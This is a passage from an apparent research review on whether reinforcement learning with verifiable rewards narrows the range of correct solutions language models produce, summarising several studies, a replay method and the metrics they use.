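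Eight samples could miss rare solutions, so d'Aliberti and colleagues also drew 512 answers to each of 32 problems per task and level. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.72 distinct colorings per problem on Level 3 graphs and 1.34 of about 355 known solutions on Level 3 Python problems. It did better on PantryPlan, where it found 5 to 7 of about 16 known solutions. Across the three levels of graph problems, the second 256 answers added at most 0.27 colorings per problem, or about one per 1,000 answers, so repeated sampling finds the remaining colorings very slowly.

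The wording of the questions causes some of this concentration. The harder MathIR prompts include guidance on the order of operations. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed this guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost one more distinct solution per eight correct answers. Small models that they had trained on the benchmark gave a single solution with or without the guidance.

### Solutions a model can produce but rarely does

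A model that never gives a particular answer in 512 attempts may be unable to find it, or may favor another one. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested this on six openly available models with logic puzzles that have between two and six known solutions. They first gave each model every puzzle 32 times. Then they added just enough facts to leave one solution and checked whether the model could find it. In the coloring problem, for example, adding that vertices 2 and 3 both have color 3 would leave 331 as the only solution.

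The models could usually find a rare solution when facts added to the puzzle pointed to it. On the abstract puzzles with six solutions, a model's least common solution appeared in only 4% to 10% of ordinary answers on average. With the added facts, the models Hou and Tang examined most closely found the indicated solution 95% to 100% of the time, however rare it had been before. The extra facts do make a puzzle easier, so this doesn't prove that a model considers the rare solutions when it answers freely.

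To explain which answer becomes the favorite, Hou and Tang propose that models behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first solution they reach. In the coloring problem, a search that takes the vertices in numerical order would reach 113 if it tried color 1 first and 331 if it tried color 3 first.

For their abstract puzzles, the best rule was to start with the item that had the fewest remaining options. On new puzzles, it predicted each model's most common valid answer 63% to 69% of the time, compared with about 21% for a random guess. The rule left a substantial share of the answers unexplained, and it may not describe how the models compute their answers.

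If order determines which solution a model favors, changing the order should produce more variety. Hou and Tang measured variety as the effective number of solutions at order 2, expressed as a percentage of all valid solutions. Shuffling the presentation of the abstract puzzles raised this percentage by 28 to 43 percentage points. Telling a model to choose a valid solution at random changed it by −3 to +2 points. Shuffling also helped on graph coloring and trip planning, but not on calendar scheduling, where most models favored the earliest available time regardless of how the question was arranged.

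A low PCMD therefore shows what a model tends to do under a particular prompt, and the model may still be able to produce the missing solutions. RLVR may not have caused the concentration. Hou and Tang tested three training stages of the Olmo 3 7B Think model and found that its answers were already concentrated after supervised fine-tuning. They detected no further change after RLVR.

### Rehearsing one example of each solution

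Comparing the same model before and after RLVR gives better evidence about the effect of training. D'Aliberti and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of the five tasks with GRPO and two related algorithms, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python factors task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

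Training can change which problems enter the PCMD average. To control for this, d'Aliberti and colleagues also drew 64 new answers per problem for graph coloring and PantryPlan, and averaged PCMD over only the problems with at least two correct answers both before and after training. PCMD fell after Dr. GRPO for all three models tested, on both tasks and in every training run.

To counter the loss, they use a method called replay, which stores each correct solution the first time the model finds it, up to 16 per training problem. Later training steps then raise the probability of the stored solutions, giving each equal weight however often the model has produced it.

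If a problem has k stored solutions and p₁, …, p_k are their probabilities, the idealized training loss is

−(1/k) Σᵢ log pᵢ = −log P_B + log k + KL(u ‖ q_B).

P_B is the total probability of the stored solutions, q_B is the way that probability is divided among them, and u gives each an equal share. Reducing the loss therefore raises the total probability of the stored solutions and spreads it more evenly among them. Apart from a constant, the loss is the UCPO objective of Lochab and colleagues with τ = 1, applied only to stored solutions. The loss used in practice matches this objective only approximately, because it averages log-probabilities over the tokens of one stored text per solution.

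Replay also keeps pushing up a solution's probability when the solution becomes rare, whereas the push from ordinary training fades. In the softmax setting, replay's push is proportional to 1/k − pᵢ, where k is the number of stored solutions and pᵢ is the solution's probability. With four stored colorings, this difference is 0.249 for a coloring whose probability has fallen to 0.001, close to the maximum of 0.25.

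The table shows the effect of adding replay to two algorithms, averaged over the tasks. Pass@8 is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Algorithm | Change in pass@8 | Change in PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dr. GRPO | +0.337 | +0.294 |
| Falcon3-1B | Dr. GRPO | +0.442 | +0.271 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dr. GRPO | +0.279 | +0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MaxRL | +0.307 | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | MaxRL | +0.133 | +0.049 |
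| Qwen2.5-3B | MaxRL | +0.154 | +0.088 |

Both measures rose in every row, but greater variety does not explain most of the gain in pass@8. In a separate test with the smallest model, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored only the first solution to each problem. Rehearsing that one solution raised pass@8 from 0.44 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 when they stored all the solutions found. PCMD rose from near zero to 0.22 with one stored solution and to 0.37 with all of them.

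The models trained without replay were also fairly weak baselines. On Python factors, only 1.5% of the smallest model's groups had the mix of correct and incorrect answers that GRPO-style training needs, so its training had almost stalled, while replay always provided a training signal. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned training without replay separately for each task, its pass@8 improved on four of the five tasks. In the two tuned comparisons they report, graph coloring and PantryPlan, replay still had a much higher PCMD.

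Replay doesn't always do better than a KL penalty. On PantryPlan, the KL penalty that kept the smallest model's PCMD at 0.93 also gave a slightly higher pass@8 than replay (0.825 compared with 0.797). Replay's PCMD was only 0.56. The starting model's answers were already varied on this task, though random guessing may explain part of that variety, since each answer is a string of six binary digits and on average about 18 of the 64 possible strings are valid.

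Replay also raised pass@32 on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where the checker compares only final answers. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, pass@32 was 0.767 after Dr. GRPO and 0.850 with replay. Because each problem has one correct final answer, the program could store only one solution per problem. The gain therefore could not have come from balancing different solutions, though someone who saw only the pass@32 scores could easily have concluded that it did.

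### When one option disappears

A second solution is useful if the first stops working. To test this, d'Aliberti and colleagues removed one option from each task, such as an ingredient in PantryPlan or an operation in Countdown. They used only removals that invalidated some known solutions but not others. They took four answers that had been correct before the removal and checked whether any were still correct.

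Comparing models on only their correct answers removes the advantage of higher accuracy. Suppose the most common solution in the earlier four-solution example stops working. The probability that at least one of four previously correct answers still works is 1 − 0.25⁴ = 0.996 for policy A, 1 − 0.85⁴ = 0.478 for policy C, and zero for policy B, which has only one solution.

Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that a working answer remained by 20 percentage points on graph coloring and by 8 to 10 points on Countdown, Python factors and PantryPlan. It made almost no difference on MathIR, which makes sense because replay had barely increased the variety of MathIR solutions. The gains over MaxRL were smaller, and after two options were removed, replay did about 5 points worse than MaxRL on Countdown.

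In another test, the models could try up to eight more times if none of their original eight answers still worked. Replay increased the share of MathIR problems with a valid answer by 21 percentage points. Its MathIR solutions were hardly more varied, so most of this gain must come from better accuracy. The test restricted to correct answers is therefore better evidence that variety itself is useful.

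D'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are synthetic and that their lists of known solutions may be incomplete. They also note that replay can preserve only the solutions the model finds during training, and that the number of solutions does not measure how good they are, since an unusual solution may be risky or costly even if it passes the checker.

The results also depend on the rule for telling solutions apart. A coarser rule for Python factors treats returning 7 or 13 for 91 as the same choice. Under that rule, replay's advantage in distinct@8 fell from 0.43 to 0.08 at Level 2 and from 0.42 to zero at Level 3. Most of the effects on the other tasks remained under a coarser rule. D'Aliberti and colleagues also tried replay on programming problems written by people. The share of correct samples during training rose by 1.4 percentage points, but they do not report whether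 the solutions became more varied.

### Similar pass@32, different variety

Rath and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 grade-school problems from GSM8K. One was GRPO, and the other was to have the model answer each problem eight times, then fine-tune it on its shortest correct answer. They trained three models with each method and tested them on 100 new problems, with 32 answers per problem.

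| Measure | GRPO | Fine-tuning on own correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| Pass@8 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| Pass@32 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Change in different final answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Change in entropy of final answers | −0.164 | +0.091 |

In every training run, one method increased variety and the other reduced it. A third measure, the entropy of the model's token choices, showed the same pattern. The methods differed clearly in pass@1 but not in pass@8 or pass@32.

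However, each GSM8K problem has only one correct final answer, so the number of different answers is mostly a count of mistakes. A more accurate model will usually give fewer different answers. Rath and colleagues checked how much this mattered by measuring variety among only the wrong answers, using four from each problem. The share that differed was 0.873 for GRPO and 0.898 for fine-tuning. This gap is so small that accuracy probably explains most of the original difference.

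Rath and colleagues therefore also looked at correct solutions alone. For each problem, they pooled the correct solutions and calculated the share of three-word sequences that were unique. The share was 0.436 for GRPO, 15% lower than the 0.512 for fine-tuning. GRPO's solutions were longer, and longer texts repeat more phrases, but the difference was still 14% with every solution cut to at most 157 words.

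Cutting the solutions to the same length doesn't equalize the number of solutions in each pool. Judging by pass@1, GRPO had about 11% more correct solutions per problem, so its pools had more text and more chances for repetition. This probably explains only part of the gap, but drawing the same number of correct solutions from each model would have removed the doubt. The measure also depends only on wording, so the experiment doesn't show that GRPO reduced the number of strategies.

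The study is also small. The checks on correct and incorrect answers used only two training runs per method because a software error had overwritten some of the data. Rath and colleagues calculate that they could have missed a real difference of 2 to 3 percentage points in pass@8 or pass@32. They also note that another group found GRPO increased token entropy in larger models, so the direction of the effect may not generalize.

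GSM8K has little room for improvement at pass@32, so Rath and colleagues also used 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. GRPO was ahead of fine-tuning at k = 1 and k = 2, but from k = 4 onward they could no longer distinguish the two. Neither method significantly improved on the original model. GRPO led at small k because fine-tuning lowered the original model's scores there by 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

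### Rewarding rare strategies

Rath and colleagues only measured variety, but Hu and colleagues changed the GRPO reward to encourage it. They used a larger language model to sort the answers to each problem by strategy, then divided each answer's GRPO score by f^α, where f is the number of answers with the same strategy and α sets how strongly f affects the score.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains three correct ones that use the quadratic formula, one correct one that factors, and four wrong ones that use neither method. GRPO gives each correct answer a score of +1 and each wrong answer −1. With α = 1, the formula answers get +1/3 each and the factoring answer keeps its +1, so the two methods receive the same total. If the four wrong answers share a strategy, they get −1/4 each, while a wrong answer with a unique strategy would get −1. The rule therefore discourages the model from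 trying a rare method that often fails.

Training with the new reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average pass@k on AIME problems, for k from 1 to 64, from 0.131 to 0.160, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 0.116. Pass@k also rose in physics and medicine, though often only slightly. These results show that the model solved more problems, but they don't show that it used more strategies on any of them.

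More relevant evidence comes from comparing the model's answers with human solutions. Hu and colleagues collected several published solutions to each of 20 AIME problems and counted solutions with the same basic idea as one strategy. They then drew 32 answers per problem from the model and checked by hand which of these strategies appeared in the correct answers. They call the share of strategies found cover@32.

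The trained model scored the same as the original on 16 of the 20 problems and higher on the other four. On one geometry problem, the original model found two of the five human strategies and the trained model found all five. On a counting problem, the original found one of four and the trained model found three.

The gains come from recognizable strategies rather than wording, but the evidence is thin. If neither model were better, all four differences would favor the same model about one time in eight. Cover@32 can also rise with accuracy because a strategy counts only if it leads to a correct answer. Most importantly, Hu and colleagues compared their model only with the one they started from. Without the same test on a model trained with ordinary GRPO, we cannot tell whether the reward for rare strategies caused the gains.

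The comparison would be worth making because, in the separate Cov@16 experiments, rewarding strategies that a model judge identified reduced the number that an independent judge found. Hu and colleagues had people judge the strategies, so their test did not rely on the judge that supplied the reward.

### Larger solution sets and practical tasks

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists every valid answer to three kinds of puzzle: inferring causal graphs, reconstructing block structures from a top-down view, and finding logical expressions that fit a set of observations. Sinha and colleagues used the same kinds of puzzle to test their correction for rare outcomes. *HypoSpace* separately scores the share of proposals that are valid, the share that do not repeat earlier ones, and the share of all valid answers that the model finds.

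The models often kept giving valid answers as the number of possible solutions grew, but they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the total. This can happen when a few solutions have most of the probability. If K common solutions have total probability α, N independent samples contain at most K + N(1 − α) different solutions on average. Suppose a puzzle has 100 solutions, and two of them make up 99% of a model's answers. Even if every answer is correct, 100 samples would contain at most three different solutions on average.

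The share of solutions found can fall well below 100% by chance, even for a model that uses every solution equally often. The number of proposals usually equals the number of solutions, so if the proposals were independent, some would be repeats and such a model would find only about 63% of the solutions. *HypoSpace* describes independent samples in one place, but its task definitions give the model its earlier proposals, which would make a higher score possible.

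*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) uses practical tasks based on real data, in which models design molecules, repair software vulnerabilities, find bugs, suggest diagnoses and search for evidence. A program checks each result and determines whether it adds something new. For example, two molecules with the same core structure count once, as do two successful repairs that change the same functions.

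The experiments covered 24 configurations of four models, which varied in temperature and in whether reasoning was on. In four of the five tasks, the configuration with the best coverage after one attempt was not the best after the full 5 to 20 attempts. The five configurations with the best single attempts had an average coverage 12.1% below that of the best configuration, and the five with the most varied raw outputs averaged 11.0% below it. Part of each shortfall is unavoidable, because even the five configurations with the best coverage would average somewhat less than the single best.

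Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 improved coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, but the quality of a single attempt fell in 25 of those. Coverage here is a version of distinct@k, so a higher score could come from better accuracy alone. Some tasks also rely on fixed lists of accepted results, so a plausible diagnosis missing from the list gets no credit, and two quite different repairs to the same function count as one.

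### What each design rules out

The table compares how well the six studies guard against the three errors described at the start of the section.

| Study | Accuracy mistaken for variety | Wording mistaken for a new solution | Too few samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| d'Aliberti and colleagues | Ruled out by PCMD on problems that qualify in both conditions | Ruled out by the checker, though some distinctions are minor | Up to 512 answers per problem for one model and 64 for some trained models |
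| Hou and Tang | Ruled out by measuring valid answers only | Ruled out by comparing complete solutions | 32 answers per problem, plus direct tests of rare solutions |
| Chen and colleagues (HypoSpace) | Partly: validity has its own score, but more valid proposals can find more solutions | Mostly ruled out, though equivalent logical expressions can count separately | Usually one proposal per known solution |
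| Le Bronnec and Yokota | Not ruled out | Ruled out by a rule for each task | Scores at 5 to 20 attempts, estimated from larger pools |
| Rath and colleagues | Partly, by checking correct solutions alone | Not ruled out | 32 answers per problem, but two training runs for the main checks |
| Hu and colleagues | Not ruled out | Ruled out by human matching | 32 answers per problem, but only 20 problems |

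The studies that best control for accuracy and wording use puzzles with short answers that a program can compare. Hu and colleagues examine the strategies that mathematicians care about, but on few problems and without controlling for accuracy. A stronger test would apply their human strategy labels to an equal number of correct answers from the original model, a model trained with ordinary GRPO and a model trained with the new method.
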